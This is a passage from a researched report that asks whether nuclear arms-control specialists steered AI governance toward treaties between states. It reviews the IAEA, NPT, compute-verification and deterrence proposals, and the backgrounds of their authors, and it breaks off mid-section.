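# Did nuclear-trained experts push AI governance toward treaties between states?

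## What is the charge, and what is the nuclear model it refers to?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and agreements that governments and companies use to try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, politicians, company heads and researchers have often looked for ideas in the system that states built after 1945 to contain nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that it stays peaceful. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. Others go further and propose treaty limits on computing power or deterrence between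 rival AI powers.

Critics charge that specialists in arms control and nonproliferation taught the AI governance field to focus on treaties between states, and that this focus suits AI poorly. Arms control means agreements between rival states that limit the making, testing, holding or use of weapons; nonproliferation means efforts to stop a technology from reaching more states or groups. On this view, people from both fields look for governments that can sign agreements, assets that can be counted and threats that can hold rivals in check. AI offers little of this. Private firms build most of it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. The technology also spreads by download, and ordinary domestic law already covers many of its uses. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework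 for AI Governance*, by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz in AI Frontiers, also argues that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical measures.

Defenders of the nuclear analogy point out that domestic law cannot bind a foreign rival, and that no government will hold back on a dangerous technology merely because its rival has promised to do the same. Nuclear negotiators spent decades finding ways to check such promises. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how checking worked under three types of nuclear agreement, and argued that the difficulties for AI could be reduced to a level that states have handled before, if they concentrate on specialized chips and prepare the methods early. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the analogy and defends it on broader grounds.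 She argues that nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and examples of plans that failed, and makes bold proposals respectable, even where the two technologies differ. She also counts it as a useful lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to work for AI. That makes the analogy very hard to discredit, but it does not answer critics who worry about what people neglect while they study the nuclear case.

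### Who counts as nuclear-trained

In this report, a nuclear-trained expert is someone whose training or main career was in nuclear arms control, nonproliferation, safeguards or nuclear strategy. This includes analysts and scholars as well as negotiators and inspectors. Ankit Panda, a senior fellow in the Nuclear Policy Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, qualifies. Altman and Guterres borrow nuclear ideas but do not qualify. Neither does Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. The definition also excludes engineers and lawyers who regulate the safety of nuclear power stations, because the charge concerns habits of mind formed by weapons diplomacy.

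Without this distinction, every speech that mentions the IAEA would count against nuclear specialists, including speeches they disagree with. For example, LaRoche and Panda (2026), who both hold posts in nuclear policy, argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks and should come first.

### What states built after 1945

The model at issue is a state-centric treaty model, in which governments are the main actors and an agreement between them is the main tool. Its earliest nuclear version was also the most radical. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), this authority would have owned the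 world's uranium and thorium mines, overseen nuclear research and production, carried out inspections and licensed countries to produce nuclear energy.

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took the proposal to the United Nations that June with stricter terms. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would start to destroy its bombs only once the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and creating measures to enforce the ban afterwards. Neither government changed its position. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

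Historians emphasize different causes of the failure. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* stresses that Moscow never meant to negotiate seriously and was pressing ahead with its own bomb, though it also records that Washington would not give up its weapons without controls. Summerscales gives more attention to the Soviet view that the plan was a way to preserve American dominance. In both accounts, the two sides could not agree on who had to give something up first. Hatz reports that researchers who apply the case to AI mostly take it as a warning that a rival will not accept a plan that locks in the leader's advantage.

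What followed was more modest. The IAEA inspects and advises where Baruch's authority would have owned. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, then gave the agency's inspections their central place. Panda, in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), describes the treaty as an exchange in three parts:

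- States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them.
- In return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and they accept checks that their use of it remains peaceful.
- States that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 promise to work toward disarmament.

The exchange depends on a line between peaceful and military use. Klyman and Piliero consider that line clear in the nuclear case, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. They find no such line in AI, where the same system may help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, disagrees about the nuclear case. She points out that most proliferation crises involved disagreement over where the line lay, which governments settled by negotiation. If she is right, the lack of a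 ready-made line for AI is a weaker objection than it seems, although someone would still have to draw one for a technology with far more uses.

### Two kinds of checking

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. In the nuclear field, the word covers two quite different tasks. Panda and McKeon observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that AI thinkers who borrow from the field often switch between the two.

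The IAEA's safeguards work inside a state to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted a significant quantity of potential weapons material from a civilian nuclear programme. Enrichment plants need regular inspection because the same kind of centrifuge that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. The operator therefore declares how much uranium enters the plant and how much leaves as product and waste, and inspectors compare those declarations with their own measurements. Although the operator may be a private company, the state concludes the safeguards agreement and answers for a breach.

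In arms control verification, each state checks whether its rival is keeping their agreement, and the method depends on what they agreed. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to make sure that no banned missile left it, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Panda and McKeon place this treaty at the intrusive end of the range of verification methods. At the other end they put the network that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty entirely from a distance. The Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, uses the slogan "trust but verify" for verification between the superpowers and "never trust, just verify" for inspections of civilian nuclear material.

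A campaign text by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society, shows how easily the two are confused. The Center writes that nuclear rivals had to verify each other's warhead numbers and know whether a device was meant for a weapon or a power plant, as if one system had done both. It also credits new technology with making agreement possible, whereas Panda and McKeon consider politics the main obstacle throughout.

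IAEA safeguards are strictest for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and the agency does not count American or Russian warheads. An AI agency that copied this model would mainly inspect countries with little advanced AI and leave the United States and China largely uninspected. A proposal for those two governments to limit each other is a proposal for arms control, with mutual inspection and something for each side to trade, even if it is called an "IAEA for AI."

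That older system of treaties is in poor condition. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, as McNamara (2024) recalls in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT survives, but its review conference that spring was the third in a row to end without consensus, as Williams (2026) notes in *Disarmament by Replacement*. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a return to the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers" instead of two. This weakens the political case for the nuclear model more than the case for its methods, since the inspectors at Votkinsk did their job for as long as both governments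 wanted them there.

### The AI side of the comparison

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations. It appeals to people with a nuclear background because it comes from specialized chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers. Kahn and Horowitz, who reject the comparison with uranium, acknowledge that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and itself depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Compute accounting, which means keeping and checking records of chips and the operations they perform, would be the AI counterpart to bookkeeping at an enrichment plant.

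Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers keep some of these models on their own servers and sell access to them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and modify the parameters, which are the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Klyman and Piliero stress that very little can stop such a model from spreading after its release, and that users can cheaply remove its safety restrictions with further training. The result is diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to more developers, states and users. Unlike a centrifuge, which has to be physically shipped across a border, a model's parameters can be sent over the internet, and the recipient does not need the chips that trained the original.

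### Three claims to test

The charge combines an accusation about people, a criticism of ideas and a claim about history. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin:** nuclear-trained experts brought the treaty model into AI governance. | They wrote the early, influential proposals or advised those who did. | Company heads, computer scientists or UN officials proposed the model first, and nuclear specialists arrived later or objected. |
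| **Content:** the model omits companies, diffusion and domestic law. | Leading plans place duties only on states and offer no answer to open-weight release. | The same plans provide for licensing, company audits or liability, or rely on national law to reach developers. |
| **Effect:** the model steered actual governance. | Drafters of adopted rules drew on nuclear precedents, or governments set domestic rules aside in favour of a treaty. | Governments took their rules from other fields while the treaty plans stayed on paper. |

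In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) present work from an April 2026 event where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with arms control datasets, with AI governance as one of the subjects. This is direct evidence that the nuclear field now exports its methods, but the event took place almost three years after Altman's testimony, so it cannot show who introduced the idea. A position paper for AI researchers, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), suggests some demand for these methods among AI researchers. It uses nuclear arms control as its main framework, partly because the AI community already shares intuitions about deterrence. It is also possible that people outside the nuclear field supplied the slogan and specialists supplied the detail.

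The content claim has force only where a treaty is meant to provide most of the governance. A treaty proposal can leave consumer protection to national law without neglecting it. One of the four groups into which Hatz sorts her 43 works deals entirely with domestic safety regulation, including liability and the powers of regulators. This does not refute the critics, because Hatz calls the group relatively new and its nuclear lessons come largely from the regulation of power stations. The group shows that nuclear history has lessons for domestic law, but not that arms controllers passed them on.

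Evidence that nuclear-trained experts changed AI governance has to come from rules that governments have adopted. Hatz finds that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. But she also notes that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on frameworks such as product safety law and responsible innovation. She chose her 43 works because they use nuclear thinking, so they cannot show how far it prevails in the field as a whole.

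Nuclear language in government is weak evidence too. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. But the commission was borrowing the idea of a race, which is close to the opposite of a treaty. The complaint about wasted effort will be the hardest to settle, because proving it requires a case in which someone gave up a workable domestic measure to pursue an international one. The large number of papers about treaties doesn't prove that this happened.

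## Who brought nuclear models into AI governance?

Most people who proposed nuclear-style institutions for AI came from AI companies, law, economics and the study of catastrophic risk. A few nuclear-trained experts took part early, but they wrote little of the work that became well known, and several objected to that work. The stronger evidence that nuclear-trained experts brought these models into AI governance concerns advisers and reviewers.

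### Historical studies before ChatGPT

The earliest work in Hatz's review dates from 2015. Katja Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studied the danger of superhuman AI. She wrote about Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret and warned policymakers. Hatz reports that Grace found Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best.

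In 2016, Edward Geist argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that states had to manage it. Geist is a Cold War historian who held a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford at the time, so he counts as nuclear-trained. Hatz groups him with authors who expect formal verification of software to fail and who borrow norms, contacts between experts, and confidence-building measures from arms control. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notifications, lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting what a state may have. The first nuclear specialist in the sequence was therefore already recommending something looser than a treaty with inspections.

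In 2019 Matthijs Maas, a scholar of international law, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons for arms control of military AI. He confined the comparison to weapons, because AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology. In 2022 Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, similarly looked for narrow military capabilities where rivals might want limits and could check compliance.

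Two other studies came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford University. In 2021 the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe examined the Baruch Plan. They found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, because the bomb had made people question their assumptions. They also found that secrecy had damaged deliberation inside governments and trust between them. In 2022 the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about threats to humanity's survival, studied the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies had penetrated despite extraordinary security. He concluded that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety research just before it built a very powerful system.

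Grace and Ord wrote mostly about scientists and secrets, and Zaidi and Dafoe studied a plan that failed. None of these authors was simply promoting an "IAEA for AI." In 2021 the lawyer Simon Chesterman did propose an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but it took the release of ChatGPT to bring the idea to a wide public.

### The spring of 2023

*Going Nuclear?*, by Backovsky and Bryson, traces the public debate back at least to April 6, 2023, when *Wired* published an article by Rumman Chowdhury calling for global oversight of AI. Chowdhury is a data scientist who had led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics. Backovsky and Bryson also name the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as an advocate of a body like the IAEA, and describe Altman as joining Chowdhury and Marcus.

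On May 22, days after his Senate testimony, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence. By this they meant systems far more capable than human-level AI. The agency would oversee efforts above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. They thought that tracking compute and energy use could make this workable.

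The founders also proposed that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, that individual countries then put it into law, and that the international agency come last. Each country would still decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind. The founders suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Much of this is closer to licensing companies than to arms control, even though the name comes from the nuclear field.

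A week later, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compared the scale of the danger from AI to that of nuclear war but proposed no institution. People who accepted the comparison could easily go on to ask what the world had done about nuclear war.

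At a press briefing on June 12, a reporter asked UN Secretary-General Guterres whether the United Nations should bring governments together on AI. He replied that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). When a second questioner pressed him, he said he liked the IAEA model because the agency rests on solid knowledge and has some regulatory functions, even if limited ones. He also mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive and other experts had recently attended a meeting of his senior managers. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) presented his remarks as support for a proposal by AI executives.

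Guterres praised the IAEA but did not commit himself to a treaty model centred on states. In the same briefing, he doubted that fixed rules could govern most of AI. He wanted governments to agree on some red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control. For the rest, he said, norms written today would probably be out of date tomorrow, so governments, companies, scientists and civil society would have to keep revising codes of conduct together.

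Nuclear specialists responded within weeks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the idea, naming Altman and Guterres as proponents. Patricia Lewis is a nuclear physicist who has spent most of her career in arms control. Backovsky and Bryson, who defend the IAEA as a model, list five "experts in the nuclear field" as opponents. They use the label loosely, since the five include Bill Drexel, who worked on technology at a defence think tank, and Divyansh Kaushik, who took his doctorate in machine learning. But Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, clearly fit it. So in the first public round of the argument, people from AI mostly proposed the nuclear model, while people from the nuclear field mostly warned against it.

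### From the IAEA to other models

The range of proposals soon widened. In July 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues from OpenAI, universities and nonprofits described four possible international bodies. TIME's *How the U.N. Plans to Shape the Future of AI* summarizes them:

- an agency like the IAEA that sets standards and monitors whether developers meet them;
- a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC);
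- a partnership like the vaccine alliance Gavi, to spread the benefits of AI;
- a joint research effort on AI safety, like the European physics laboratory CERN.

The following month Robert Trager, a political scientist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors drew on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Their proposed organization would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Trager argued that powerful states were more likely to accept this because it was less intrusive.

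Other authors used different nuclear models. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, modelled "Chips for Peace" on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny essential inputs to states that stayed outside. Nicholas Emery-Xu, an economist, and two colleagues adapted the NPT into an "NPT+", which would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI under norms of use and a scheme for sharing benefits. In 2025 the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, drew on nuclear deterrence to propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

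Hassabis has cited the IAEA as a guide, but he has not been strongly attached to that model. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted an international body resembling the IPCC and CERN. In February 2025 he insisted that rules for AI had to be international but had no specific plan for achieving this, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he spoke again of scientific collaboration, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) presents as a "CERN for AI."

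Hassabis's most detailed plan, from July 2026, is modeled on financial regulation. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* describes an American watchdog that would vet frontier models before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that the AI industry would fund it and that it would answer to the US government. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Hassabis evidently treats the IAEA as one precedent among several, and he chose a regulator of companies for his full scheme.

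### What Hatz's review can show about origins

Hatz has a joint post at Uppsala University's peace research department and its Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. Her searches combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation", "IAEA", "atoms for peace" and "CERN". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and kept works that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose was to offer insight into AI risk or governance. She found more works in the reference lists of those she had kept.

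She dropped works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations about AI, and works that wanted existing treaties or law to cover particular AI applications such as weapons. This left 43, which she sorted into four problem areas:

- the early development of transformative technologies;
- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements;
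- domestic safety regulation.

Hatz's count of 43 is limited as evidence about treaties. She treats Cold War competition as part of the nuclear domain, so she includes a study of the Space Race. Her search also picks up proposals modelled on CERN, which does basic physics and has no part in controlling weapons. Her exclusions probably remove some of what nuclear specialists write about AI, since a short article against the analogy may contain no close study of a nuclear case, and arms controllers often work on extending existing agreements to new weapons.

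Her remark that nuclear models look dominant in proposals on catastrophic risk and international security is based on two reviews of AI governance proposals, not on a count of the 43 works. One of the reviews is an appendix to a study that is itself among the 43. The remark is an impression, given in her introduction without any measurement. Her position also gives her a professional interest in the value of nuclear history, which she calls "indispensable" to research on global AI governance. This interest does not invalidate her search, which others can repeat, but it is a reason to rely more on her description of the literature than on her verdict.

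Hatz did not classify authors by profession, but her bibliography gives some evidence. Of its 59 entries, 40 date from 2023 or later, so most of this literature appeared after ChatGPT, and much of it after Altman had made the comparison famous. Trager co-wrote five of the works Hatz discusses, and Dafoe co-wrote three. One small network of AI governance researchers, with roots in Oxford, produced part of this apparently broad turn to nuclear history.

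### The authors' backgrounds

The table below covers twelve proposals that recommend a nuclear institution, agreement or strategy as a model for governing AI internationally, or offer one as an option. Each proposal appears in Hatz's review or in accounts of the 2023 debate, and has a lead author whose career is public enough to classify. Other works also meet these conditions, so the count is illustrative.

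| Proposal | What it takes from the nuclear field | Lead author's training or main career | Nuclear-trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geist, 2016 | Managing an arms race through norms and expert contacts | Cold War historian, nuclear security fellow | Yes |
| Maas, 2019 | Lessons of arms control for military AI | International law | No |
| Chesterman, 2021 | An agency modelled on the IAEA | International law | No |
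| Scharre and Lamberth, 2022 | Limits on specific military capabilities | US Army, then Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Borderline |
| Chowdhury, April 2023 | Global oversight, with the IAEA as a precedent | Data science and political science | No |
| Baker, 2023 | Verification through AI chips | Stanford researcher, contractor for OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | An inspecting agency like the IAEA | Altman: technology business | No |
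| Guterres, June 2023 | An agency inspired by the IAEA | Engineering, then politics | No |
| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | An IAEA-like body as one of four options | AI company research | No |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | "Atoms for Peace" | Law | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, 2024 | The NPT | Economics | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Deterrence | Computer science | No |

One lead author in twelve is clearly nuclear-trained. A looser definition would also include Scharre, a specialist in weapons policy. Even if a few authors were misclassified, nuclear specialists would still be a minority.

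The method is biased because it counts only lead authors. RAND, an American research organization that has worked on nuclear strategy since the 1940s, published a study of nuclear history and AI governance in 2025 with Geist as its third author. Counting all contributors would find more nuclear specialists like him. Counting objections as well as proposals would also find more, but as objectors, which would make it harder to claim that nuclear specialists brought these models into AI governance.

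### Why outsiders chose the nuclear model

If nuclear specialists did not write most of these proposals, their form must have another explanation. Company leaders had an obvious reason to cite nuclear technology, because everyone recognizes its danger. Altman and his co-founders called nuclear energy "a commonly used historical example" of a technology that threatens humanity's existence, and mentioned synthetic biology as another. They were repeating a comparison that others already used.

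OpenAI may also have had self-interested reasons for comparing AI to nuclear technology. Röhrlich argues that people who build systems for regulating a technology are also claiming leadership in it. She points out that "Atoms for Peace" helped legitimize nuclear development despite its risks and drew public attention away from the military atom. OpenAI's proposal has some of the same features. It reserved strict oversight for future systems and said that society's likely approaches to the AI of 2023 seemed appropriate. OpenAI also argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail, so developers had to "get it right." An inspectorate is consistent with that conclusion because it lets development continue.

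One weakness of the self-interested reading is that the proposal would have put its heaviest burdens on the largest developers, including OpenAI, and exempted smaller competitors. Guterres was cautious about the industry's motives. He found it interesting that the people leading AI development were the first to call for regulation, and said it was unclear exactly what some of them meant by it.

Concern about extinction explains more of the pattern. Very few technologies have seemed able to destroy civilization, so anyone who believes AI could will find few precedents apart from nuclear weapons. The earliest entry in the sequence came from an institute that was by then working on that danger, and Ord is a philosopher with the same concern. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* observes that advocates of a global AI agency tend to argue from existential risk, and that Guterres and others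 build on the resemblance to early fears about nuclear technology. This explanation also fits Hatz's impression that nuclear models cluster in work on catastrophe and security. If the habits of nuclear professionals were the main cause, one would expect far more of the authors to come from that field.

Critics could make a weaker version of the origin claim, that the nuclear age was an important source of the state-centric treaty model. Dafoe and Trager trained in political science, and scholars of international relations developed much of their theory of rivalry, deterrence and cooperation with nuclear weapons in mind. A researcher can acquire a preference for agreements between states from that discipline without ever working on a nuclear treaty. This argument would not support the charge against nuclear-trained experts, since people who go on to study trade or climate policy receive the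 same education.

### Advisers and reviewers

A list of authors can leave out influential people, and the most important case is at the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill as his envoy on technology in June 2022, a year before endorsing an IAEA-like agency for AI. Gill's doctorate from King's College London was in "Nuclear Learning in Multilateral Forums", according to ECOSOC (2025), the UN's economic and social council, and he served as India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Before that, he headed the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry from 2013 to 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill*. He is nuclear-trained by any reasonable definition, and he had direct access to Guterres, the official who did most to make the idea respectable among governments.

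TIME reported in September 2023 that Gill's office would draw up the shortlist from which Guterres would choose up to 32 members of a UN advisory body on AI. The body's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency. Aki Enkenberg, an official at Finland's foreign ministry, called this a "hasty move" because nobody had yet checked whether existing UN bodies could do the work. Gill denied that the wording favoured a new agency.

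But Gill did not want a copy of the IAEA. He told TIME that he had studied the agency's history and did not "believe there's a cut and paste", but that international control could expand later if the risk grew. Of the four models Ho and colleagues had described, he singled out the joint research effort as a classic problem for international collaboration. There is no public record of what he told Guterres before the June briefing. He may have suggested the IAEA, or merely failed to talk Guterres out of it. Guterres referred to wider discussions and to the meeting Altman attended. The case partly supports the origin claim, because a nuclear-trained expert promoted a UN agency for AI, but it does not show that he introduced the nuclear template.

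Nuclear models may also have entered AI governance through OpenAI. Its founders thanked Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Anna Makanju, John Schulman, Helen Toner and Wojciech Zaremba for help with their May 2023 proposal. None of them is known chiefly for nuclear work, although Makanju had worked on European security in the Obama administration. At least one of them, Leung, also advised on Baker's paper on nuclear verification. Baker thanks her for guidance on the choice of research question and for comments on drafts. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team and published the paper in April 2023, the month before the founders called for inspections and the tracking of compute. Nothing in the founders' proposal shows that they used the paper.

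Baker also thanks John Carlson and Warren Stern for feedback, without giving their affiliations. A John Carlson ran Australia's safeguards and non-proliferation office for about two decades, and a Warren Stern directed the US government's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office. Given the subject, these are probably the same men. If so, experienced nuclear officials commented on one of the most detailed early studies of how to verify an AI treaty, but that doesn't show that they steered it. In a footnote, Baker records that an expert reviewer disagreed about how serious one obstacle had been in past negotiations, but keeps the original assessment.

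Nuclear specialists probably had more influence on the paper through their published work. Baker, who came from outside the nuclear field, was answering a question from an AI company, and most of the books he used were by nuclear professionals. His account of how nuclear verification works comes mainly from a nonproliferation textbook and the texts of the treaties. His account of how states negotiated it relies partly on Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START.

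## What have nuclear specialists themselves recommended for AI?

Most of the nuclear specialists who have published views on AI advise against copying nuclear institutions. For frontier AI, they mainly recommend audits, testing, better company safety policies and contacts between experts, and some put national regulation first. When they do propose agreements between states, these usually cover military AI, where governments are the obvious parties. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, the best-known exceptions, called for talks with China on AI arms control in general, but they also wanted mandatory safeguards for new models.

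### Two objections from June 2023

Stewart (2023) responded to OpenAI's proposal within three weeks in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. He thought the agency was a poor model for governing artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches human ability across most tasks, though he granted that it might seem a reasonable one. He argued that safeguards and nonproliferation rules had grown in response to urgent global threats, whereas nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He concluded from the nuclear case that states must agree that a threat is real, and on what it is, before they will act on it together.

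This objection is more to the timing of an AI treaty than to the idea of one. It would weaken if governments agreed about the danger.

Afina and Lewis also doubted the danger, writing later that June that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI and that fear of one was distracting the public from harms to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups. But their main objection was technical. They expected IAEA-style inspections to fail for AI because inspectors can detect tiny traces of the special materials a nuclear bomb requires, while software leaves no such traces.

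Afina and Lewis drew their alternatives from outside the nuclear field. At the national level, they suggested a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release and sale of AI products. Developers would launch products in stages, undergo audits and assess direct and indirect risks. They also recommended studying the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and the rules on editing human genes. Internationally, they preferred a body like the IPCC to collect evidence, or an expanded International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency whose conferences regularly revise the rules for radio. Neither body would carry out inspections, and most of the binding duties would fall on developers.

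Lewis is therefore a clear counterexample to the charge, because after a career in arms control she recommended something close to drug regulation. Afina is a less certain case, because she worked on security and technology in general at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Later criticism of the analogy

In a 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda warned that "fissile material is not compute." The IAEA can define a "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium because physics largely determines how much a bomb needs. Panda considers it much harder to set a comparable figure for compute, since data, training methods and design also affect how dangerous an AI system is. He is also sceptical about a bargain like the NPT, because it would have to offer something to the countries that lead in AI, to those close behind and to those with very little.

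The lessons he does take from the nuclear age are largely about organizations. He attributes the Cuban missile crisis and other dangerous moments to misperception, poor communication and bad incentives more than to the existence of the bomb. For AI, he therefore stresses the safety culture of whoever deploys the most powerful systems, as well as technical work on the systems. He also recommends vetting the people who operate AI in sensitive settings, as the United States does for those who handle its nuclear weapons. A government or a company could adopt either measure without a treaty.

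Panda and Christopher LaRoche then published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. In their podcast that October, they used a nuclear precedent to support their call to govern AI at home first, saying that domestic control is the harder and more urgent task for nuclear weapons too, which is the opposite of the lesson the critics would expect them to draw from nuclear history.

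Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who has written a book on the nonproliferation system, also used a nuclear comparison to draw attention to companies. She compares the American president's "sole authority" to order a nuclear launch with the position of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who make decisions about releasing models that other people could misuse on a large scale. She acknowledges that the harm from AI would be less direct, since it would come from whoever misused the model. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Gibbons objects to treating AI as a new Manhattan Project, a phrase that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, adopted in 2025. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

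Daniel Poneman, who ran nonproliferation policy at the White House in the 1990s and was later deputy energy secretary, had made a related point two years earlier. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) wrote that governments could no longer hope to monopolize AI, because the money, the intellectual property and the main actors were all in the private sector. He was writing about what an American government department could do, and he compared the race for AI with the wartime race for the bomb mainly to show how different they were.

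The Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin, quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), says that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely and that checking a comprehensive ban is "practically impossible" in technical terms. He cites the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. Kozyulin is a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and previously spent years at the PIR Center, a Moscow institute known for its work on nonproliferation. He worked there largely on conventional arms and new technology, so he only partly fits the definition of a nuclear-trained expert. His objection about verification concerns a total ban, which is harder to check than a limit on a few very large training runs.

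### Which parts specialists would borrow

Kissinger and Allison published their proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. Both were nuclear-trained. Kissinger wrote an influential book on nuclear strategy in 1957 and later helped negotiate the first agreements limiting American and Soviet strategic arms. Allison wrote a standard study of the Cuban missile crisis and worked at the Pentagon on the nuclear weapons left in former Soviet republics.

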